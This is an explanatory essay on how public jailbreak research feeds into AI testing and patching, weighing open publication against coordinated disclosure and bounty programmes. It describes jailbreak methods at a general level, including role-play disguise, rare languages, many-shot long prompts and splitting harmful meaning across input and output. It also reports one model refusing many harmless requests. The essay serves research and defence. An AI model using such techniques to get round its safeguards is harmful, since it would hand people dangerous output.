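# How public jailbreak research shapes what gets tested and what gets patched

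## What a jailbreak is and how a published one reaches tests and patches

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past safeguards meant to stop harmful or disallowed output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of internet text, some of which deals with weapons, malware or fraud. This first stage of training doesn't teach a model to withhold such material, so developers then train it on examples and ratings of good and bad answers until it declines certain requests. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked six models questions from 13 forbidden categories. When the questions were asked without a jailbreak, the models trained on human feedback showed resistance, while Dolly, an early open-source model, answered about 86% of them.

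This training makes a model tend to refuse harmful requests, most reliably when they resemble the training examples. Many jailbreaks therefore disguise a harmful request, for example by presenting it as a scene in a story or writing it in a rarely used language.

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a malicious prompt into an exploit, the wording that gets past the safeguards, and a payload, the harmful request itself. A universal jailbreak is an exploit that works with almost any payload, while a narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour. Strangers can reuse a published universal jailbreak for their own purposes, but a narrow one is little use to anyone who wants a different behaviour. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests AI models), Xander Davies likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe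 for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information, as opposed to a single toxic remark.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sets its safeguards to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error. A minor jailbreak gets past the safeguards only for requests within that margin.

### Where a developer can respond

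A patch is any change a developer makes in response to a known attack. The simplest patch is a filter, a fixed rule that blocks inputs or outputs containing certain patterns. A developer can also update a safety classifier, a separate, usually smaller model that blocks requests or outputs it classifies as harmful. Or the developer can retrain the main model to refuse the attack on its own.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, compared several such defences. They gave each defence one successful example of each attack strategy, had a language model write about a thousand imitations of each example, and used those to update the defence. Pattern-matching rules and a retrained classifier both cut the success rate of the same attacks by a factor of more than 15. The rules lost far more of their effect than the classifier when the attacks were altered.

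Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples, which it generates from written rules about what is and is not allowed. The first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It checked the user's input and the model's output separately, and attackers learned to spread the harmful meaning across the two. The later version therefore checks them together.

Developers can update a classifier much faster than the model because it is small and does one job. Retraining it takes labelled examples and modest computing power, and the model can stay unchanged. Retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, and a change that closes one gap may alter behaviour elsewhere, so the developer has a lot to retest. Piet and colleagues write that this is why the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks.

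In a June 2026 case, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. In under three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms on ordinary coding work. Anthropic took longer to update the same model's biology classifier, spending several weeks rewriting the rules behind it, consulting experts and retraining it.

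Most large developers run several safeguards at once, review usage later, and ban persistent offenders. As a result, people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who announced a jailbreak soon after the model's launch. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak and pointed to its classifiers. Using several safeguards also doesn't stop every attack. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

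### From discovery to patch, and back to discovery

First, someone has to find the attack. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with or without its developer's consent. People still do much of it by typing prompts themselves, but some of the search is now automated. Before the preview of its GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The delay at this step is how long a weakness exists before anyone notices it.

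The finder then decides whether to publish at once, tell nobody, or use coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected developers first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. Publication lag is the time between an attack's discovery or private report and its appearance in public. It is close to zero for a screenshot on social media but longer for academic work, because projects typically stay confidential until the paper comes out (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*).

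Once an attack is public, other people copy it into an attack corpus, a stored collection of known jailbreaks used to test models or train safeguards. Peng and colleagues built theirs by using an open-source toolkit to apply six published attack strategies to harmful requests from a public test set. Each strategy represents an attack family, a group of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness with different wording. The delay at this stage is the time between an attack's publication and its addition to the corpus, and a corpus that nobody updates misses more of the published attacks every month.

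Testers run the corpus against a model. A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker adjusts to the particular defence. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge, usually another model, counts as successful. Developers use both their own collections and academic ones. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, against jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods, and its safety report for GPT-5 the year before included results on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark, according to SC Media. Testers don't use a newly added attack until the next round of testing, which may not come until the next model.

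To patch a reported jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, mitigates it and tests again. How long this takes depends on where the fix goes and how serious the developer thinks the attack is. Some attacks exploit a fundamental capability of the model, and Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for some of these taking a long time to patch.

After the patch, attackers look for a variant. When Shen and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts on a November 2023 version of ChatGPT, the success rate of about 71% of them fell below 10%, which suggested that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard. When they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. The last delay is the time between a patch and the first working variant.

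The steps do not always come in this order. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 led to a patch without first entering a public corpus, and some attacks remain in public collections for months without a patch. Developers and government testers also repeatedly test and patch safeguards in private before release. For example, UK AISI tested prototypes of OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testing began again.

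### History, 2022 to 2024

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and within weeks its users were sharing jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. Many were role-play prompts that asked the chatbot to speak as a character without restrictions. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of the people most active in this scene between December 2022 and January 2023. They found that knowledge about jailbreaks was scattered across screenshots, chat groups and blogs. A few prolific users kept collections that became public resources, which model developers also used.

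Shen and colleagues later gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that appeared between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, nearly four in five posted only once, while 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. Until August 2023, most of the prompts appeared on Reddit and the chat platform Discord. From September, more than three quarters appeared on prompt-sharing websites.

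JailbreakChat was the best known of the early websites. Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, set it up in early 2023 to collect prompts from Reddit and other forums, along with some of his own (Metz, *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, April 2023). Visitors could submit jailbreaks, which were posted after brief vetting, and logged-in users voted them up or down according to whether they worked. The page ranked prompts by net votes, so the public could see what currently got past ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues found no updates after May 2023, but Piet and colleagues say the site was maintained into 2024.

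The site was small; Shen and colleagues took 79 prompts from it and 405 from a larger rival, FlowGPT. Its influence came from its readers, who included researchers and OpenAI. Researchers used its prompts for an early classification of jailbreaks, and Piet and colleagues used archived copies of its pages for part of the dataset they built to follow attacks over time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts, said the company was considering a bounty programme, and wrote that "democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models".

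In July 2023 the work moved from forums into machine-learning research. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed that a computer could generate universal jailbreaks, and that attacks developed on small open models often worked on commercial chatbots. They shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. The same group released AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing attacks, and in 2024 other researchers followed with larger or more standardised benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench. These benchmarks let different papers report success rates on the same requests.

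### Who gains from publishing and who from silence

Academics produce much of the public material. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified 107 public red-teaming datasets and repositories: 39 from universities alone, 34 from universities working with companies, 19 from companies alone and 15 from open-source communities. They also interviewed 22 people who make or use such datasets, 15 of them doctoral students. The interviewees' motives included filling technical gaps, entering competitions and strengthening models after an attack, preferences that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues place within a research culture that prizes novelty. One interviewee disliked work on rewriting prompts because it contributed little technically. Academics therefore have a reason to keep a finding private until the paper is ready, but little reason to do so afterwards. The study is a weaker guide to people in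 industry, since only three of the 16 invited agreed to be interviewed.

The hobbyists who jailbroke models in 2022 and 2023 mostly did it for its own sake. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed spoke of curiosity and fun, and many also worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the weaknesses in public. Attention also mattered (one interviewee had a post that 100,000 people saw), as did the hope of a job. These are all reasons to post a jailbreak. But the interviewees also knew that prompts stop working as developers update their models, which gives anyone who wants a jailbreak to keep working a reason to hide it. Such people are largely missing from the study because Inie and colleagues recruited among those who posted openly.

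Bounty hunters report attacks to a company, usually for money. A company has little reason to pay for an attack it can read on Reddit, so bounty hunters benefit from keeping an attack private at least until they have reported it. Anthropic takes reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with outside security researchers. Anthropic's proposed draft scale for grading these jailbreaks has four scores, one of which measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero, so publication alone can raise a jailbreak's severity rating.

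Public attacks help developers in the way Brockman described, because thousands of strangers test their products for free. But these attacks also embarrass developers, and someone may misuse them before a patch is ready. With private reports, developers can set the pace of the repair and decide how much to tell everyone else.

Government institutes such as UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depend on developers for early access and sometimes for versions of a system with certain protections switched off. Publishing a working attack would put that access at risk and could help an attacker, but saying nothing would leave the public with only the company's own claims to rely on. In his talk, Davies compromised by reporting how long the attacks took but not how they worked. His team broke one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already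 public, and needed more than seven hours to break another model released six months later.

### Three views and four questions

Supporters of open publication argue that making attacks public leads to better tests and faster patches. Supporters of coordinated disclosure argue that developers should hear first, because publishing an attack before it is patched helps people who want to misuse the model. Critics of jailbreak papers think researchers should write fewer of them, because the papers draw effort away from more important problems and towards legible threats, which are threats that someone can state, demonstrate and score in a form outsiders can quickly check.

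Much of the disagreement turns on four questions of fact:

- How far do published attacks decide what researchers and developers test?
- Does a model that resists known attacks also resist new ones?
- What does a reported attack change in a deployed model?
- Which attacks do people use in practice, and which never enter the public record?

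## The case for publishing attacks openly

Supporters of open publication want attacks published in enough detail for others to run them. They reason that defenders can fix only the weaknesses they know about, and that attackers either have a technique already or will soon find it, so keeping it secret protects few people. They expect publicity to push slow developers into acting. Publication also alerts every developer with a vulnerable model at once and lets outsiders check companies' claims about their safeguards.

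Most researchers who publish attacks give some warning first. Chao and colleagues, in *JailbreakBench* (2024), shared their attack prompts and results with leading AI companies before making them public. But they published while attacks still worked. In the paper's tests, one attack succeeded against GPT-4 78% of the time.

Developers have also made this case. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack in which a very long prompt full of invented examples leads a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Anthropic gave several reasons for publishing. The attack was hard to fix, and more researchers working on it might find a remedy sooner. The company had already told academics and competitors in confidence, and wanted such sharing to become normal. The attack was also so simple that someone else would probably find it soon, if they hadn't already. Finally, Anthropic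 thought the models of the time could not yet do catastrophic harm but later ones might, so it was better to deal with the problem early.

The argument that publishing an attack reaches every developer depends on attacks working across models, and many do. Chao and colleagues tested one method, which combines a handwritten template with an automated search, on four models from three makers, and it succeeded between 78% and 93% of the time. Someone reporting it privately would have to contact all three makers, and would still miss the companies running their own copies of the open models.

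Publishing attacks lets other researchers check claims about them. Chao and colleagues complain that others can't reproduce much of the earlier work because researchers withheld prompts or code, or tested commercial models that kept changing. Success rates also depend on the judge used to score the answers. When Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with human experts on 300 examples, agreement ranged from 56% for a judge that looked for set phrases to about 91% for the best language model. Anyone with the original prompts can rerun them and score the answers with a better judge. The team's own success rates for one well-known attack were lower than earlier reports, which they attribute mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

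### The ethics argument in JailbreakBench

JailbreakBench includes a public store of working jailbreak prompts, so Chao and colleagues had to defend releasing them. They made three arguments.

One argument for publishing attacks openly is that the code for most jailbreak attacks is already public, so malicious users can produce jailbreak prompts themselves. This is a good defence of collecting known attacks, but it doesn't cover the first publication of a new one.

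Later work suggests that withholding an attack's code makes little difference once a paper describes the method fully. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, built a system of AI agents that reads a jailbreak paper and writes a working version of the attack. It rebuilt 30 published attacks, eight of them from the text of the paper alone, in an average of 28 minutes each. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. The system also helps defenders, since Fang and colleagues built it to add new attacks to benchmarks faster than manual work, which takes weeks or months.

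Chao and colleagues also argued that most of the information their prompts elicit is available through search engines, and that the prompts cover only a limited set of harmful requests. This describes the answers fairly but is less true of the attacks, because some of the prompts use a general template that other people can reuse for different requests.

Chao and colleagues also argued that developers can train models on the shared prompts. JailbreakBench's website likewise says that the prompts can speed up the safety training of future models. Chao and colleagues expected this benefit but did not test it. Peng and colleagues' experiment gives it some support, since a classifier retrained on a single example of each attack strategy blocked most attacks of the same kind.

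Even cautious research can depend on attacks that others have published. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) introduces no new attacks and releases nothing that would facilitate misuse, but all of its experiments use existing attacks and established benchmark datasets.

### Whether publicity makes vendors faster

The same dispute arose earlier in software security. In the 1990s, some researchers grew tired of vendors ignoring private reports and began posting flaws to public mailing lists, a practice known as full disclosure. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, describe a debate between supporters of full, immediate disclosure and those who wanted limited disclosure or none.

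In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), members of the same group then measured how vendors responded to disclosure. They combined records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports between researchers and vendors, and SecurityFocus, a site that hosted a full-disclosure mailing list. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. This is the best evidence for the publicity argument. Vendors were also slower to respond to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which suggests that a trusted go-between speeds up repairs too.

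The data are observational, since the people who found the flaws chose whether to publish them, and they may have chosen differently for different kinds of flaw. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalysed the group's data for 2001 to 2003 and found that, in the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch. The blogger suspected this was because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first.

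The blogger then adjusted for severity and other factors and concluded that patches took about 35% longer after private disclosure, but warned that the model fitted the data very poorly. The conclusion also seems to be reversed. The post uses a Cox model, which estimates how different factors affect the rate at which an event happens. Here the event is a patch, so a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and on average the published coefficients imply faster patches after private disclosure. The reanalysis therefore doesn't support the 2006 result.

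A later industry study also counts against the publicity argument. According to a press release on TMCnet (2020), Kenna Security, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws with public attacks. They found that releasing an attack before a patch existed did not create urgency among companies to fix the problem.

The evidence that publishing jailbreaks gets them patched is mostly anecdotal. Chao and colleagues tested the most popular template from JailbreakChat, an early prompt-sharing site. It worked 90% of the time on Vicuna, an open model built by academics, and never on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched the template because it was so popular. That is plausible, but the template also failed every time on Meta's Llama-2, which refused more than 60% of harmless requests in the same paper. A template can therefore fail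 because a model is cautious in general, as well as because its developer patched that template.

Publicity may work better for chatbots than it did for software, because a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can protect every user at once. Software users have to install a patch, and Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite evidence that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

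### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a technique secret does little good if attackers would soon find it anyway. Software researchers have tested this premise by measuring rediscovery, in which two parties independently find the same flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, used a private collection of more than 200 attacks on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public fix. It counted how many of the flaws other people found and disclosed over periods of different lengths. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used records of more than 2,600 reported flaws, including some in Chrome and Android, and counted those that more than one party had reported.

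| Source | Flaws | Share that others also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, over 90 days | 0.87% (median) |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, over one year | 5.76% (median) |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, over 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009 to 2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2016 to 2017 | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | All flaws in the dataset | 12.7% |

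The two studies measure different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build attacks for private use may look for different flaws, and use different techniques, than people who intend to report what they find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also points out that their figure counts only flaws that became public, while critics of secrecy worry most about adversaries who find the same flaw and tell nobody.

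Rediscoveries are easy to miscount, even in software. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier admitted that the first version of their paper had counted many automatically generated duplicates in Chrome's database as rediscoveries. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

Ablon and Bogart note that people can use a low rate of overlap to argue for either side. It may mean that flaws are very hard to find, in which case keeping one secret is fairly safe. Or it may mean that flaws are so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case fixing a single flaw protects people only a little, because attackers can use another. But any chance of an adversary finding the same flaw may be too much if the consequences are severe.

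Nobody appears to have published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, but there are good reasons to expect it to be higher than the rate for software flaws. Finding a software flaw usually takes technical skill, while anyone with a chat window can try a jailbreak. Very many people do, and simple ideas such as role-play occur to lots of them. Severity may also matter. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, found that people rediscover severe flaws more often than others. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, the universal ones that companies most want to hear about would also be the hardest to keep secret.

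Any rediscovery rate for jailbreaks would depend on what counts as the same jailbreak. Software flaws have a location and a cause that reviewers can compare. Two people will hardly ever write the same long prompt, and a string of nonsense characters found by a computer search may never turn up again, but both could easily belong to an attack family that others have discovered. The rate might be close to zero if only exact wording counts as a match, but it could be very high if any attack from the same family counts. The family rate matters more for this argument because an attacker needs only one wording that works.

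Companies that pay for jailbreak reports could sort them by attack family and date to work out how often a second person finds the same weakness, and how soon. Anthropic, for example, received 113 reports through HackerOne during the programme described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The timing matters because companies only need to keep a weakness secret until they patch it. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

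AI is also changing how easily people find flaws. Lbath and colleagues point out that coordinated disclosure assumes discovery is scarce, and they found that the number of publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested rediscovery directly, with modest results. Three AI models each made three attempts to find each of six known bugs. GPT-5.5 found the assigned bug in five of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. The test dates from May 2026, and the best models have improved a lot since then. If AI makes rediscovery common, the case for long periods of secrecy gets weaker for both software flaws and jailbreaks.

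### Why a jailbreak is harder to remove than a bug

The comparison with software has a serious weakness. A software patch usually removes a particular mistake from the code, and most patches succeed. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% left part of the vulnerability in place. A jailbreak may instead exploit a general behaviour of the model that the developer may want to keep.

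Anthropic's long-prompt attack is a good example. Language models are useful partly because they can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Anthropic found that the attack grew more effective with more examples, following a power law, the same kind of mathematical pattern that describes how models improve at harmless tasks. It often worked better on larger models, which tend to learn better from examples. Limiting prompt length would be the simplest complete fix, but it would take away a feature that users want.

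Anthropic tried training the model to refuse prompts that looked like the attack, but the attack still worked once it included more examples. Classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. ITPro's *A new LLM jailbreaking technique could let users exploit AI models* quotes the researchers' warning that it may not be possible to mitigate the attack fully.

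This weakens the claim that publication leads to a fix, because a developer can respond to a public jailbreak and leave the underlying weakness in place. Supporters of openness can reply that such weaknesses most need outside help. A vendor can correct a coding mistake alone, but nobody yet knows how to remove some of these general tendencies, and researchers can't work on a problem they haven't heard of. Anthropic gave this argument as its first reason for publishing. It is a good argument for describing the weakness, but it doesn't show that researchers also need to release prompts that work on current models.

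### The time before a patch

The most serious objection to open publication is that anyone can use a working attack until the developer blocks it. Blocking an attack can take much longer than building one from a paper. Fang and colleagues' agents turned papers into working attacks in about half an hour, while Anthropic needed almost three weeks to train a classifier against the technique Amazon's researchers found in Claude Fable 5.

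Advocates of openness answer that secrecy doesn't close this gap either, since some attackers may already be using the technique. Software offers evidence for this. Lbath and colleagues cite a study that found that attacks on zero-day vulnerabilities lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw. That average covers only flaws that attackers found, so we can't use it to estimate how often a new finding is already in use. Even when a few skilled people already have a technique, publishing it gives it to many more.

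Another answer is to patch faster. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its safeguards against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. Someone planning serious harm would spend most of that day on other parts of the plan, so they might get only a few useful answers before the jailbreak stopped working. Publishing a jailbreak would be much less risky if the developer patched that fast. But the developer would have to notice the attack and patch it within a day, and some attacks have no effective patch. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change so far in how long software vendors take to fix reported flaws, even though AI can now help.

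Advocates also argued in 2024 that a successful jailbreak did limited damage, because models mostly repeated public information and could not yet cause a catastrophe. That argument is much weaker now. In April 2026, as Lbath and colleagues recount, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, almost always without human help, and restricted the model to selected partners. Jailbreaking a model like that could give an attacker a vulnerability that is not publicly known.

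## The case for reporting attacks privately first

Supporters of private reporting want developers to learn about a jailbreak before people who might misuse it do. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker, known as Trim, who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. A reliable jailbreak can be worth money to people like Trim, and publishing one before it is patched gives it to them for free.

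Supporters disagree about what should happen after the report. Some bounty programmes require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract under which the finder may never be free to discuss the jailbreak. Coordinated disclosure also starts with a private report, but the secrecy has a time limit. The two approaches look the same for the first few weeks, which is probably why people often treat them as one position, but after that they differ greatly in what they let other developers and the public learn.

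### Secrecy with and without a time limit

Coordinated disclosure comes from software security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe the norm that researchers and vendors settled on after years of conflict. A researcher kept a flaw private for a few months while the vendor worked on it, but could tell other affected companies in confidence. CERT/CC, which has coordinated such reports since 1988, brokered fixes between vendors and published an advisory afterwards, so no single vendor could keep a finding secret permanently.

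The time limit keeps some of the pressure that supporters of open publication value, because vendors know the flaw will become public even if they do nothing. It also gives the finder a reason to cooperate, since an academic who needs a publication or a hobbyist who wants credit can wait three months much more easily than indefinitely.

The best argument for indefinite secrecy is that publishing after a time limit relies on the patch having made the attack harmless. Patches do that less often for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Even a "fixed" jailbreak can give attackers a good starting point, and it may still work on another company's model. If the jailbreak helps someone build a biological weapon, a developer could reasonably decide that no publication date is safe.

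A contract also lets the developer share more with the people testing its safeguards. Anthropic gives its bounty hunters free access to a protected model and a set of harmful biological questions to try on it, which would be hard to justify if the hunters could publish everything. The developer can also pay testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that, without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

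These are good reasons to withhold working prompts, but much weaker reasons to hide that a jailbreak existed. An attacker learns very little from the news that a model had a universal jailbreak in March and that its developer took five weeks to patch it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly propose letting NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allowing researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

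Keeping one jailbreak secret may also protect less than it seems to. In research by one of the two, combining simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the four frontier models tested. If other models are similar, an attacker who never hears about a particular bounty report can probably find another jailbreak that works.

### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak in 2026

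The options depend heavily on the company and the type of harm.

| Developer | Route for jailbreaks | Who can use it | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty campaigns, for example on biological risk | Accepted applicants | NDA |
| Anthropic (biology) | Ongoing bounty, up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA, even after a fix |
| Anthropic (cybersecurity) | Unpaid HackerOne programme for Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Until the finder and Anthropic have coordinated timing |
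| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside its products | Any user | No NDA |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | Anyone | No NDA |
| Meta | Excluded from its vulnerability programme | n/a | n/a |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out the terms for biology. People can apply at any time and, once accepted, submit reports at any time. Anthropic pays for new universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers and produce detailed answers to its biological questions. In earlier programmes, it raised the top reward from $15,000 to $25,000. Those programmes covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the current one focuses on biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the current programme as covering all four, so it may be narrower than their account suggests.

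Participants can say publicly that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or details of the classifiers or models they tested. Anthropic can store, share or publish what they submit indefinitely, including findings that participants can't discuss without permission.

OpenAI divides its programmes differently. The public safety bounty it launched in March (OpenAI, 2026) covered problems such as attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, but excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI said it periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Between campaigns, someone who finds a serious jailbreak has no obvious way to be paid for reporting it, although OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have clear, separate fixes.

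OpenAI's examples partly explain this policy. It doesn't want reports of jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. A company with more than a billion users could easily receive thousands of those. But this is a reason to accept only serious reports, which would include a universal jailbreak for weapons information.

Anthropic's cybersecurity channel is the closest to coordinated disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can use it without signing an NDA, that finders can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and that finders can warn other affected developers. They think outside pressure explains the difference from the biology programme, since Anthropic opened this channel after the US government intervened over Fable 5. That may well be right, but the difference in subject could also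 be a reason. Companies can often fix their software once they know about a new hacking technique, but people's vulnerability to a new pathogen can't be fixed in the same way.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Those programmes cover conventional security problems, such as a flaw that exposes other users' accounts. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on the reporting tools in its products.

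Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues' experiment supports that point. Google is right that some underlying weaknesses have no quick fix, as Anthropic's trouble with very long prompts showed. But a company can accept a report without promising a quick fix, and it can't start even long-term work on an attack it hasn't heard about.

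When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they found two options. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no confirmation that anyone received the report. A user can also submit a legal form for content that breaks the law in their country, but Google warns that this doesn't guarantee any action. Neither option has a place to describe how a jailbreak works, which is the information a safety team would need most.

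### Grading, warnings and silence

Even where a channel for private reports exists, the developer decides how serious a jailbreak is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that researchers can't see the scoring rules and that a finding rated most severe at one company might be considered minor at another. Anthropic confirms that it rates findings using an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. Developers have a reason to rate findings as less severe, because they like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing.

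Secrecy is also partly justified here, because a full rubric for biological answers could itself show people which details matter most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask only for enough detail for a biosecurity or cybersecurity expert to judge whether a finding qualifies, and for an independent expert to hear appeals. For cybersecurity, Anthropic hopes its draft severity scale will let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in the same terms.

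The bigger problem for public safety is that finders may not be free to warn other companies. Many jailbreaks work on models from several developers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs don't clearly allow a finder to report such a jailbreak to any developer but the first. Someone who accepts a bounty from Anthropic could therefore know that a rival's model has the same weakness but be unsure whether telling the rival would breach the NDA.

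The developers can share the information themselves. Anthropic's terms allow it to pass on submissions, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. This might work better than leaving each finder to contact every company. But there are no public figures on how much the developers share, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish some. The agreement also doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the forum, such as a university running an open model, will be warned.

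Developers sometimes don't respond to private reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address that SpaceXAI gives for problems with its models. The report included screenshots and redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply. Gleave, whose non-profit FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, has had a better response. Developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how severe its findings are, set their own schedules for updates and don't guarantee that they will act.

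Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. If a developer records a serious risk and someone later suffers harm, a court could use the record as evidence of negligence. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after public criticism.

This shows that liability worries at least one developer, but not that any developer ignored a report because of it. An understaffed company might also leave reports unanswered, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Ignoring a report isn't obviously safer in court either, since an automated reply can prove that the company received the warning. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with paid channels, solicit reports even though they also have plenty to lose from lawsuits.

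The terms may be putting some people off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe mostly critical reactions on Hacker News to OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, including one from a user who was interested in the subject but found the NDA too demanding. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. These are anecdotes, and people who were happy with the terms had less reason to comment. We'd need to know how many skilled applicants turn the programmes down, which only the companies could count.

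Both critics have a stake in the question. Barton-Cooper had a report ignored, and Gleave runs an organisation that does this kind of testing. But their main claims about Anthropic's contract are easy to check, and its terms support them.

### From safe harbour to a shared reporting system

The people doing the testing made the first proposals for fixing this. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. Researchers who tried to make a model misbehave could lose their accounts or, at worst, be sued. Companies had already suspended some researchers' accounts without warning.

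Researchers asked AI companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. The US Department of Justice had already set a precedent in software security by saying that prosecutors shouldn't charge good-faith researchers.

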